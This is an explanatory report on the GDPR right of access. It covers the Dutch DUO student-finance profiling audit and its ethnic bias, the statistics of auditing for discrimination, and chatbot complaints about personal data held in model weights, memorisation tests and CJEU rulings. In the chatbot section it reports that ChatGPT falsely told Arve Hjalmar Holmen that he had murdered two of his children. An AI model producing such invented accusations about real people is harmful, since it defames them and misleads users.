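$R_1$ is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. $R_2$ comes from a table of students' ages and distances from their parents, in which young students registered close to their parents get the most points. $R_3$ adds at most 30 points for older students who moved out young and have stayed at one address for years.

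*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the full scoring tables. Under these tables, a 19-year-old registered seven kilometres from her parents gets 65 points for age and distance. If she studies at the lowest vocational levels, her score is 78, which is high risk because DUO's threshold was 60. She would score 52 at university, which is medium risk.

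DUO and its partners chose the criteria largely from experience and common sense. They set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, but did not document how they picked those students. Random samples from 2014 and 2017 supported some of the distance bands, but did not consistently support the age or education criteria.

A DUO employee then went through a list of students for each region, roughly from the highest score to the lowest, skipping some groups, such as couples and residents of student houses. Staff also had instructions to look for living situations such as an address near the parents, a home with little space per resident, or a young person living with elderly people who were not relatives. Staff could therefore pick someone with a lower score first. The number of visits depended on how many the contracted inspection firms could carry out.

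Inspectors made 24,000 unannounced visits between 2012 and 2022. They could ask a student to open cupboards or show clothes and medication, and if nobody was home they could question the neighbours. DUO only had to show it was plausible that the student did not live at the registered address, not prove that they lived with their parents. It could then reclaim about €2,000 for each year and add a fine.

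One student, Mohammed Elazizi, told Amnesty International that he had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. He was out all day at an internship and a taxi job, and three neighbours told inspectors that they had never seen "a student" there. A court let DUO reclaim €1,269.60 because DUO's account was plausible, but cancelled the fine because a punishment requires stronger proof.

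DUO considered the profile effective. In checks that used it, DUO found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with under 4% in the random samples. But the low standard of proof probably inflated all these figures. After June 2023, when DUO selected students at random and let them submit evidence after a visit, it found misuse in 0.54% of cases. The student population had also changed, so the chance to submit evidence may explain only part of the drop.

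### What the audit found

The formula did not use ethnicity, and DUO did not record it. To measure any effect on students with a migration background, the auditors needed Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to link DUO's records to data on where students and their parents were born. The office returned only group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to compare students of Dutch origin with students who had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The table shows how many times as likely students with a non-European migration background were to experience each outcome in 2014.

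| Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|
| High risk score | 2.0 |
| Selection for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |
| Selection, among students scored high risk | 5.5 |
| Selection, among students scored low risk | 1.8 |

The score was biased because vocational education and living close to one's parents are both more common among students with a non-European background. Lawyers call such traits proxies. The manual step made the bias much worse. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced, and suggested that the instructions may have been responsible. For example, an instruction to skip student houses shifts checks towards students who live with relatives.

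The ratio is lower for visits that found no misuse than for all visits, so visits to students with a non-European background more often led to a finding of misuse. This is weak evidence that these students cheated more, because DUO needed little proof to find misuse and the random samples were too small to test the question independently.

### How the bias came to light

Lawyers were the first to notice signs of ethnic profiling by DUO. *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (DutchNews, 2023) describes a case in which DUO sent the e-mail accusing a student of fraud to 29 others. Most of the recipients had an ethnic minority background, and the student's lawyer, Rudolf van der Ham, told the judge that the list pointed to ethnic profiling. He also asked DUO for its risk profile and said he never heard back.

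From 2021, the Higher Education Press Agency questioned DUO about the checks, and the investigative platform Investico filed a freedom-of-information request. In June 2023 they and other media reported that, by the lawyers' own classification, 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that until official statistics were available, all the evidence had relied on surnames and personal assessments.

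The minister stopped using the profile at once and apologised in March 2024. That November the government promised to reverse every decision based on the profile and set aside €61 million for compensation. The Dutch regulator, the AP, had opened its investigation only after the press reports, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO to be investigated by Data Protection Authority* (2023). The AP concluded in November 2024 that DUO had broken the GDPR, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports. A state commission has since recommended that public bodies stop data-driven profiling altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

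The profile's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, lawyers or journalists had warned DUO in those years that the criteria could cause bias, though it relied on documents that DUO provided. Amnesty International says DUO received several credible warnings from lawyers and its own staff but did not investigate them properly. DUO reviewed the profile after a scandal over childcare benefits, but checked only whether it directly used a trait such as ethnicity.

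### What an access request could have shown

According to the audit, the list that DUO employees worked from contained each student's name, sex, date of birth and address history, the parents' addresses, and the risk score and category for the current and coming month. Any account of what DUO would have sent to a student who asked for their data is an inference from the law.

Under Article 15, the 19-year-old vocational student could have demanded her score of 78, the label "high risk" and the data behind them. She could also have asked for the inspector's report, perhaps with the neighbours' names removed, and for the identity of the inspection firm. The response would have told her that a score existed, and she could then have corrected a wrong address.

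The student would have had a weaker claim to the formula, because the process was probably not solely automated. An employee chose whom to visit, and another decision followed the visit. She could have argued, as in the SCHUFA case, that DUO drew so strongly on the score that the score itself was the decision. DUO could have replied that students with equal scores had very different chances of a visit, which the audit's figures for the high-risk group confirm. The employees' part in the selection increased the bias and weakened the student's right to an explanation.

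A complete copy of her file might not have shown why an employee picked her either. Algorithm Audit found that staff followed no uniform procedure and that their methods were hard to trace. So the manual step, which added most to the bias, probably left the fewest records.

The passage of time can also limit what the right of access provides. In April 2024 the ministry sent its apology to about 5,000 students whom inspectors had visited since 2019. It told Amnesty International that, because of privacy rules, it had personal data only for those students. A student visited in 2014 may now get little from an access request.

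### Scores that nobody asks about

As with X's moderation log, a general request would have covered the score, but few students had a reason to send one. Most students DUO scored never received a visit, so the score had no effect they could notice. Even those whom an inspector visited could not see the score.

The former students Amnesty International interviewed learned about the profile only after the press exposed it. One of them, a doctor who appears under the name Karima, had lost her grant because of an address mismatch. For years she worried that she was on a list that would come up when she applied for a job or a mortgage. An access request could have addressed that worry, at least about DUO's own files.

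### When the state may refuse

Even a student who knew what to ask for might have been refused access. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict the right of access, within the limits that the CJEU applied in CK's case, to protect interests such as crime detection, budgetary matters, social security and related inspections. Dutch law uses this freedom broadly. Article 41 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR lets the controller itself set the right aside to the extent that one of the listed interests requires it.

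DUO could therefore have refused to tell a student about a planned visit, since a warning would defeat the visit's purpose, but this reason no longer applied afterward. DUO could also have argued that students who knew the weights would register at addresses farther from their parents. But the criteria were already public, so a student intent on fraud could have worked out that distance mattered without seeing a score. DUO could more easily have defended withholding the exact points than withholding the student's own total.

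Police and prosecutors work under a separate law, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. It lets countries restrict access to protect investigations, and an authority may withhold its reasons for refusing. A person who is refused access can ask the supervisory authority to check the file, but may learn only that the check took place. DUO probably fell outside this directive, because its findings of misuse were administrative decisions, not criminal charges.

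### Why one file cannot show discrimination

Suppose an agency selects 1% of group A and 3% of group B for a check. Each selected person's file contains a score, an address and a report of the visit. People in group B are three times as likely to have such a file, but their files look the same as those from group A and do not include the number of people the agency did not select.

Somebody has to compare the two rates, and small samples won't do. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none. These choices give the figures 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group:

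$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.03\times0.97)}{(0.03-0.01)^2}\approx765$$

Among 765 people from each group, the agency would have selected about eight from A and 23 from B. The organisers would need about 1,530 access requests, some 1,500 of them from people who never had a visitor. Only about 210 people per group would be needed to detect a larger gap, such as rates of 1% and 6%, which is closer to the sixfold difference at DUO.

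The rates in this example are realistic. Holstege and colleagues had check results for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in their data for 2014 and 2019, or about 1%. Pooling replies to access requests, as the British Uber drivers did, would have been harder here because most participants would have had nothing to complain about. They would also have had to state their own background, since DUO's files did not contain it. Students who had received a visit would have been the most eager to join.

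A smaller sample is enough if official statistics already show how large each group is. Suppose A and B are equally large. Half the selected people would then come from B if the selection rates were equal, and three quarters if the rates were 1% for A and 3% for B. About 30 selected people are enough to detect that difference, provided they are a random sample of everyone selected.

In the lawyers' count, 367 of 376 clients had a migration background. This was alarming, because estimates by Holstege and colleagues imply that about 19% of students with a usable score in 2014 had a non-European background, which is a slightly narrower category. But clients who hire a lawyer are not a random sample. Algorithm Audit later found that students with a non-European background made up 79% to 85% of those who objected to DUO's decisions, which broadly confirmed the lawyers' impression.

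### How limited data mislead outside auditors

Auditors who obtain data on many people can still reach the wrong conclusion if the data are incomplete or altered. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Access Denied* with two models they built from public American data. One predicted whether 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other whether 221,702 people in New York State had public health insurance. The team first measured the difference in treatment between racial groups using good data. They then made the data worse in various ways and repeated the audit, using 100 random splits of each dataset.

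Small samples sometimes reversed the apparent direction of the bias. In one test, the model was seven percentage points more likely to label Black people than White people as future reoffenders. But in more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of the samples of 500, it appeared to disadvantage White people instead.

Missing data also made the audits less reliable. To protect privacy, an agency might remove some of a model's inputs before sharing data. The insurance audit became unreliable after two or three of the least important inputs were removed, and the parole audit after five to seven. Where the real disparity was large, removing inputs made it look smaller. Values missing only for the disadvantaged group also distorted the estimates, sometimes when just 1% of the values for the main inputs were missing.

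Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the real records, performed worst. Some organisations offer it to auditors instead of the real records to protect privacy. Every generator the team tried understated the disparities, and one, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal regardless of the actual disparities. An agency could therefore share synthetic data in good faith and appear to treat groups equally when it doesn't.

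Group totals worked much better. Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to tables of the model's results for each group, which makes it hard to infer anything about one person. The audits usually remained accurate, except with small samples or a lot of noise. Similarly, in the DUO case, totals rounded to the nearest ten were enough to expose the bias. But totals can't show what causes a disparity, and the DUO auditors could not determine why the manual selection was so skewed.

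In the simulations, auditors knew everyone's race and whether each prediction had been right. Outside auditors often know neither, so real audits may go wrong more often.

### Registers, freedom-of-information requests and official audits

Other routes to information cover some of what an access request leaves out:

| Route | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | One person's data, score and visit report | Other people's results |
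| Public algorithm register | That a system exists, its purpose and the data it uses | Individual scores and results by group |
| Freedom-of-information request | Internal instructions, formulas and statistics | Personal data, and anything the agency may lawfully withhold |
| Official audit | Linked records, results by group and internal documents | Any person's own file |

An algorithm register, such as the one the Dutch government runs for public bodies, helps most with systems nobody has heard of. A student who finds DUO's profile there knows she has a score to ask for. But DUO's criteria were public for eleven years before the scandal, so a description alone would probably not have exposed the bias. A register would be more useful if each entry also gave selection rates by group. Zaccour and colleagues want agencies to release such figures by default, with noise added, so outsiders don't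 have to request them.

Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request, even someone the agency holds no data on, but the results vary. DUO complied with Investico's request. Amnesty International asked the ministry in September 2024 for the instructions given to inspectors, and had not received a decision when it published its report two months later. A request also can't produce a statistic that the agency has never calculated, and DUO had no figures on migration background.

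In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net examined the fraud model used by France's family benefits agency, although it had no claimants' records and couldn't run the agency's model. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the group rebuilt the model from what it knew of the design and tested it on invented examples of typical claimants. This method can show which kinds of people a model scores as risky, but not how many of them inspectors went on to check, which was the step that added most of the bias at DUO. The Dutch lawyers, by contrast, could see who had been accused but not the scores.

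Only an official audit could combine the scores, the selections and the students' backgrounds. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as sensitive and restricts its collection, but the statistics office could link the records securely and release only totals. Where no such data exist, an auditor can still look for signs of possible bias. Holstege and colleagues used a program that sorted students into clusters without using data on their backgrounds. In one cluster, 50% of the students had a high risk score, compared with 3% in another. The team estimated from the official totals that 41% of the first cluster and 10% of the second had a non-European background. The program requires every student's record, so an agency would have to run it or give an auditor access.

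An official audit also depends on someone deciding to start it. DUO took random samples in 2010, 2014 and 2017 and carried out privacy audits and yearly reviews of effectiveness, but none of these measured bias. The audit that did measure it came after journalists had counted the lawyers' clients. An agency that profiles people could avoid that delay by having a statistics office calculate selection rates by group every year.

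## Chatbots and personal data held in model weights

DUO could look up any student it had scored because each had an entry on its list. A company that runs a chatbot may have no entry for a person, yet the chatbot can still produce statements about them. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb.

noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on 29 April 2024 on behalf of a public figure it did not name, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Schrems. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date, and OpenAI had told him that this was impossible. According to the complaint, OpenAI also failed to disclose which data had led to the error or where they came from. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports OpenAI's explanation that it could only block certain prompts. A block on Schrems's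 name would also have suppressed true answers about him. noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that technical limits are no defence under the GDPR.

The Austrian authority tried to settle the dispute in May 2024. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent Schrems another reply to his access request in June, but the reply still seemed incomplete to noyb. The authority decided in September that it could not handle the case alone, because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed the complaint to its complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending that December.

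The next complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what information it had about him. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The answer also included true details, such as the city where he was born, according to Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results*.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, relies on the duty to keep personal data accurate in Article 5(1)(d), not on the right of access. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, which means training it further, so that it stops producing false results. The DPC has taken over this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

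Łukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, tested the right of access more directly in e-mails with OpenAI between March and June 2023. He received some information, but his complaint to Poland's data protection authority says OpenAI left out how it processed his data for training, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. ThePrint reports that the complainant could not find out which of his data OpenAI processed and called its answers evasive and misleading. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025) reported in May 2025 that a decision was close, but none seems to have followed.

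### Where a chatbot company could look

A chatbot company may hold someone's data in their account and chat logs, in the text it collected for training, in the model's weights, or in the chatbot's answers. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes.

The account and chat logs are the easiest to search because the company stores each conversation under an account. An access reply can contain the conversations, uploaded files, payment details and any notes the chatbot keeps about the user for later chats. If a safety filter attached a label to the account, the reply should include that label too, just as X's reply should have included its moderation labels in Danny Mekić's case.

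People without an account can also appear in the logs. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes the risk for people who write to someone whose private messages are open to an AI agent. They probably don't know that the agent exists, so they have no reason to send its operator an access request. If they sent one, the operator could search for their name or e-mail address, but only by going through other users' private messages.

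Generated answers raise a similar difficulty because each one is stored in the chat history of the person who asked. Holmen's own history contains the answer he got when he asked about himself, but if a neighbour had asked about him, the answer would have gone into the neighbour's. OpenAI could search all its stored chats for Holmen's name and send him the statements about him without revealing who had asked. The statements are his personal data even though they are false, since the duty of accuracy would be pointless if false data fell outside the GDPR.

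A search of old answers doesn't show what the chatbot will generate tomorrow, and nobody can list every answer it might produce. The company could ask the chatbot about the person and send them the results, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a false accusation appears with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

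With $p$ at 2%, a tester who made twenty attempts would see the accusation only about a third of the time, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. One answer without the accusation is therefore poor evidence that the model can no longer produce it. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, but according to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's access to web search, which can supply the right facts without changing the weights.

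The training data is much easier to search than the weights because it consists of documents. A company usually converts these documents into numbers before training, but it can convert them back. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes how search engines use an index that maps each term to the documents containing it. A chatbot company could build such an index for its training data and send anyone who requests their data the passages that mention them, with the web addresses.

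This would have helped Schrems most. If OpenAI had found a web page with the wrong birth date, he could have asked the page's owner to correct it, though finding the page would not have proved that it caused the model's error. If no document contained the date, OpenAI could have told him that the model had generated it without a source.

The amount of text makes access requests hard to answer in practice, especially for famous people or those with common names. Recital 63 lets a controller with a lot of data about someone ask them to specify what they want. Article 14 excuses controllers from notifying people whose data they got from other sources if this would take disproportionate effort, but Article 15 has no such exception. A British company could more easily object, since UK law requires only a reasonable and proportionate search.

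### How personal data get into the weights

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) describes this as extracting statistics and correlations from sequences of words.

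During training, a passage about Schrems changes many weights slightly, and passages about other people and subjects change the same weights again. The finished file therefore has no entry under his name. An employee who opened it would see only numbers and could not tell which ones hold Schrems's birthday.

Even so, the probabilities can become so high that the model reproduces a passage from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. If the model gives each correct token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 99%, it will generate the whole sentence about 90% of the time. At 70% per token, it will do so less than 3% of the time. There is no natural boundary between memorised text and other text.

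Staufer distinguishes word-for-word memorisation from approximate memorisation, where a model reproduces a passage's content in different words. A filter that only blocks exact copies will miss the second kind. Repeated training on the same data increases memorisation, and removing duplicate documents reduces it considerably.

A model can also produce a correct fact about someone without having memorised it. Holmen's name, for example, suggests that he is a Norwegian man. Staufer cites a 2023 study by Robin Staab and colleagues in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85% accuracy. Where there is little information about a person, such guesswork can produce false details.

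### How much researchers can get out

Staufer's experiment tried to separate memorised facts from guesses. It used 200 people from Wikidata, a collaborative database. Half of the people had a strong web presence and half had a weak one. Staufer wrote sentences giving each person's occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, and phrased each fact in 11 ways. The test compared each true value with 100 false ones and recorded which the model associated most strongly with the name.

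Simply picking the most probable value would favour common answers, such as a capital city as a place of birth. Staufer therefore compared each name $h$ with scrambled versions of it, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. At the setting used in the experiment, the published formula simplifies to

$$s(h,v)=\operatorname{mean}_{\tilde h}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)$$

Here $v$ is the value under test and $\tilde h$ is a scrambled name. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is lower when the model assigns a sentence a higher probability. A high score therefore means the real name makes the value more likely than similar names do.

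Suppose an invented woman, Kari Lund, was born in Bergen. The model gives Bergen a probability of 8% after her name and 2% after each scrambled name. Leaving aside a constant that is the same for all values, Bergen scores $\ln(0.08/0.02)\approx1.39$. Oslo has a probability of 30% after her name and 25% after the scrambled names, so it scores only 0.18. Bergen ranks first and counts as memorised, although a chatbot asked where she was born would answer Oslo more often. The test can detect traces that ordinary questions would usually miss, but its results do not predict what a user will read.

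The table shows results for three of the 15 models. The percentages are the average share of phrasings in which the true value ranked first.

| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with nothing memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

Phrasing made a big difference. When Staufer counted a fact as memorised if at least one phrasing succeeded, LLaMA 3.1-8B passed for over 80% of the well-known group on every type of fact. Some of these successes must be luck, because with 11 attempts and 100 false values, random ranking would put the true value first at least once about 10% of the time. But luck can't explain most of the result, and a company that tried only one phrasing would miss many facts that another would reveal.

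Adding true details about the person to the sentence, such as their citizenship, lowered the scores in every model. Staufer suspects that the extra text makes several continuations plausible. This complicates access requests, because requesters would naturally supply such details to help the company identify them. The company should run the test with and without these details.

Larger models did not always retain more. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) states that memorisation grows with a model's capacity, and Staufer found this among the smallest models. But the LLaMA model with 70 billion weights scored lower for lesser-known people than the one with 8 billion (18.7% against 22.4%). When the true value ranked first, it still stood out more in larger models. Mistral-Small-24B scored surprisingly low, and Staufer suggests that its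 developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates.

Everyone in the experiment had a Wikidata entry, including the lesser-known group. Someone like Leila, the loan applicant, would probably leave fewer traces. The experiment also used models that anyone can download, which makes the probabilities easy to calculate.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) extended the method to eight models. They could reach five of these, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, only through the provider's interface. They also ran studies with EU residents. As PPC Land explains, they tested 50 personal properties and had the models complete values from two-character prefixes instead of scoring whole sentences. They also cut the number of false values per property from 100 to 20, and the estimates of memorisation stayed comparable. If outsiders can test a commercial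 model for associations with a name, its provider can too.

Such a test does not show where an association came from. Researchers have other methods for detecting whether a particular text was in the training data, but Staufer reports that these do barely better than guessing, especially on short texts. Testing the weights therefore can't replace searching the training data.

### Whether a model contains personal data

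The data protection regulator in Hamburg, Germany, argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. In its view, training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the statistical relations between them, none of which carries information about an individual. If so, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, and nobody could demand access to the weights. People could still exercise their rights over what users type in and what the chatbot generates. Staufer notes that Denmark's regulator also held that the weights contain no personal data.

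Hamburg describes the technology correctly, but its conclusion doesn't follow in every case. A compressed file also contains no readable names, yet compressing a customer list doesn't remove the personal data. The comparison is imperfect, because decompressing a file always restores the whole original, while a model reproduces only some of its training text. For the passages it does reproduce, though, storing them as probabilities instead of sentences makes little difference to the person concerned.

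In Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC had requested, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", as Staufer quotes it, so each model must be assessed individually. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer needs evidence, such as tests of how well the model resists attacks.

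*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* discusses the legal consequences if a model contains personal data. Anyone who processes the data needs a legal basis and may be responsible as a controller, including researchers who work with a model others trained. The GDPR can apply to them even outside the EU if they process data from people in the EU. These heavy consequences may explain why Hamburg's view appeals to developers, but they don't determine whether a model contains personal data.

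The EDPB's test is the better starting point, because memorisation varies so much between models. But it only partly resolves access requests, because it classifies a whole model, while a requester wants to know what the model contains about one person. Mistral-Small-24B had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. If the model were found not to be anonymous, all 100 would be entitled to ask, but the company might correctly tell many of them that it found nothing.

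If the weights contain personal data about someone, sending that person the weights would be useless and could expose other people's data. A sensible reply would list the statements about them that the model reproduces, with the prompts the company used and how often each statement appeared. Staufer's test involved about 5,500 sentences per person (five facts, 11 phrasings and 101 values), not counting the scrambled names. A company could automate a test of this size, which is too large for a person to do by hand.

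There are also good reasons to be cautious about testing. It might generate new falsehoods about the person, and a company would mislead that person by presenting these as data it "held". The results could also concern someone else with the same name. A test of five or fifty properties would not have found the story about Holmen, because nobody would have thought to test for murder.

### What regulators have decided

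Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to fine OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the €15 million penalty in December 2024. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists other alleged violations, including failing to report a data breach and lacking age checks, but does not list any violation of the right of access. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

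A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful or whether the model contained personal data. The annulled fine was the only one for generative AI in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), so none is now in force.

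Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, has mostly worked by negotiation. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 through a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch. According to the report, the process covered about 180 products and services, and OpenAI was among the companies involved. The report has a chapter on the right to object but none on the right of access.

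According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency. The DPC told companies that they must inform people before processing their data, even if they explain the processing afterwards. An access reply always comes afterwards, so it cannot replace that notice. Olejnik should not have needed to send a request to learn that OpenAI trained models on personal data.

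The Data Protection Commission (DPC) took a firmer position on 4 December 2026 against several companies that had planned to train models on private messages their AI agents or other personalised tools could read. It told them that this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

### When a company cannot tell whose data it has

A company may accept that its training collection contains personal data but say it can't tell which data belong to the requester. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to know who people are doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it can't identify the requester, the right of access does not apply unless the requester supplies information that makes identification possible.

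Without the rule, a website that stores no names might have to start collecting them to answer access requests. But Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Jef Ausloos argued in *When Data Protection by Design and Data Subject Rights Clash* (2018) that the rule can also leave people worse off. If a company removes names and account numbers to protect privacy, its own staff can no longer find a person's data, but a determined attacker with other information may still be able to identify the person. That person is then at risk of exposure and has lost the right to see, correct or delete the data.

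One example was Apple's voice assistant Siri. Apple stored recordings under a random identifier instead of the user's name, and declined to give people access because it couldn't link the recordings to them. Yet a recording contains the user's voice and often personal details. Another example was a trial in which Transport for London used Wi-Fi signals to track phones through Underground stations. It replaced each phone's address with a code that it could not trace back to the address. Somebody who knew where a passenger had been at a few times might still have been able to identify that passenger's journey, but the passenger could not get a copy of it.

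Article 11 gives a company little protection for ordinary web pages in its training data, because the names are still in the text. Suppose Leila appears in a local newspaper article that a company collected. She can send the company the article's web address, and the company can check whether it has a copy. If her name is common, she can add her employer or home town. The company would have to show that it could not identify her even with this information, and the size of its collection would not be enough to prove that.

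The argument is stronger for chats. If a company removed account details from users' conversations before adding them to its training data, it could truthfully say that it no longer knows whose they are. But a user who had kept a copy could send the company a distinctive sentence, and an exact search would find the conversation. A user who had deleted the chat and kept no copy would have nothing to search with, although the text might still be in the training data.

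Removing names from web pages creates the clash that Veale and colleagues described. If a filter deleted Leila's name from the article but left in that she runs the only bakery in her village and once sued her brother, her neighbours would still recognise her, and the model could still learn the story. A search for her name would find nothing, and she could ask the company to search for the bakery only if she suspected that the article was there.

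A company may also delete the whole collection once training is over. That protects people from a leak, and the right of access does not oblige a controller to keep data just to answer later requests. But the model remains, and someone in Schrems's position could no longer find out whether a wrong date came from the training data. An index of everyone named in the deleted documents would be a directory of millions of people, which is a serious privacy risk. A list of the web addresses the company had used would reveal far less, and Leila could check whether the newspaper article was on it.

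## Abusive requests and the plan to narrow the right

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a company refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a fee for it. Its only example of an excessive request is a repetitive one, so it was unclear whether a person's first request to a company could be excessive. A man subscribed to the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for his data 13 days later. When the optician refused, he claimed €1,000 in compensation. Brillen Rottler went to court in Arnsberg to establish that it owed him nothing, and the court asked the CJEU whether a first request can be excessive.

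### When a first request is excessive

On 19 March 2026, the CJEU held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* that even a first request can be excessive, but that the controller must prove this from all the circumstances of the case. It must show that the person made the request with "an abusive intention", and not to learn about the processing and check whether it was lawful. The court's example is someone who artificially creates the conditions for gaining an advantage from the GDPR. A man who gives a shop his e-mail address only to request access to it, hoping that the shop will make a mistake, would fit that description.

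As evidence of abuse, the controller may cite public information showing that the person has sent many requests to different controllers and then claimed compensation. Many requests without such claims are weak evidence. In Van Kempen and colleagues' study, a researcher wrote to 454 data brokers to learn how they would respond, not to collect money. The CJEU had taken a similar view in January 2025 of a man who sent Austria's data protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months, ruling that the number alone did not make them excessive.

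Thirteen days is suspiciously quick, but an honest subscriber might request his data after two weeks, for instance because another company had started sending him e-mails. The man's history with other companies is therefore likely to matter more than the timing. The court in Arnsberg must decide whether he acted abusively.

The judgment still allows people to request their data for reasons other than data protection. In 2023 the CJEU had ruled that a German dental patient was entitled to a free copy of their records even if they wanted it for a claim against the dentist. The two rulings are compatible because the patient wanted to know what was in the records. A useful test is whether a prompt and complete reply would satisfy the person making the request. It would have satisfied the patient, but not somebody who hoped to be refused.

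The CJEU was more generous to requesters on damages. It held that the right to compensation in Article 82 covers a controller that merely fails to answer a request, which had been unclear. The damage can consist of losing control over one's data or of not knowing whether a company is processing them. The person must prove that they actually suffered such damage, and their own conduct must not have been its "determining cause". A serial claimant who provoked the refusal could therefore lose even when the controller can't prove abuse. If Leila's bank ignored her request for a year, she could claim compensation, but she would have to show that the uncertainty affected her.

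Some limit of this kind was necessary, because sending requests takes so little effort. If the 195 brokers that never answered van Kempen and colleagues had been in Europe, a claim of €1,000 against each would have come to €195,000 for about ten hours' work. But controllers can defend themselves simply by replying. For a newsletter subscriber, the reply would probably consist of a name, an e-mail address, a date and a few standard paragraphs.

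### The Commission's wording and the Council's

On 19 November, four months before the judgment, the European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025), which would amend many of the EU's digital laws at once to make compliance cheaper. It would change the grounds in Article 12(5) for refusing a request, but not what Article 15 requires an access reply to contain.

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. The Council's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026) prints the Commission's wording with the governments' deletions and additions. The table compares the Commission's and the Council's versions of the recital that explains when a request is excessive, and includes what the CJEU decided in the time between them.

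| | Commission, November 2025 | CJEU, March 2026 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Abuse means using the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data" | Another purpose is not enough without an abusive intention | Commission's wording deleted |
| Abusive intention | Examples only, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim damages | Required, for example "artificially creating the conditions" for an advantage | Required: "an abusive intention on the part of the data subject" |
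| Burden of proof | "a lower burden of proof" for excessive requests than for unfounded ones | The controller must demonstrate the intention | The controller must demonstrate the intention; lower burden deleted |
| Broad requests | "Overly broad and undifferentiated requests should also be regarded as excessive" | Not addressed | Commission's wording deleted |

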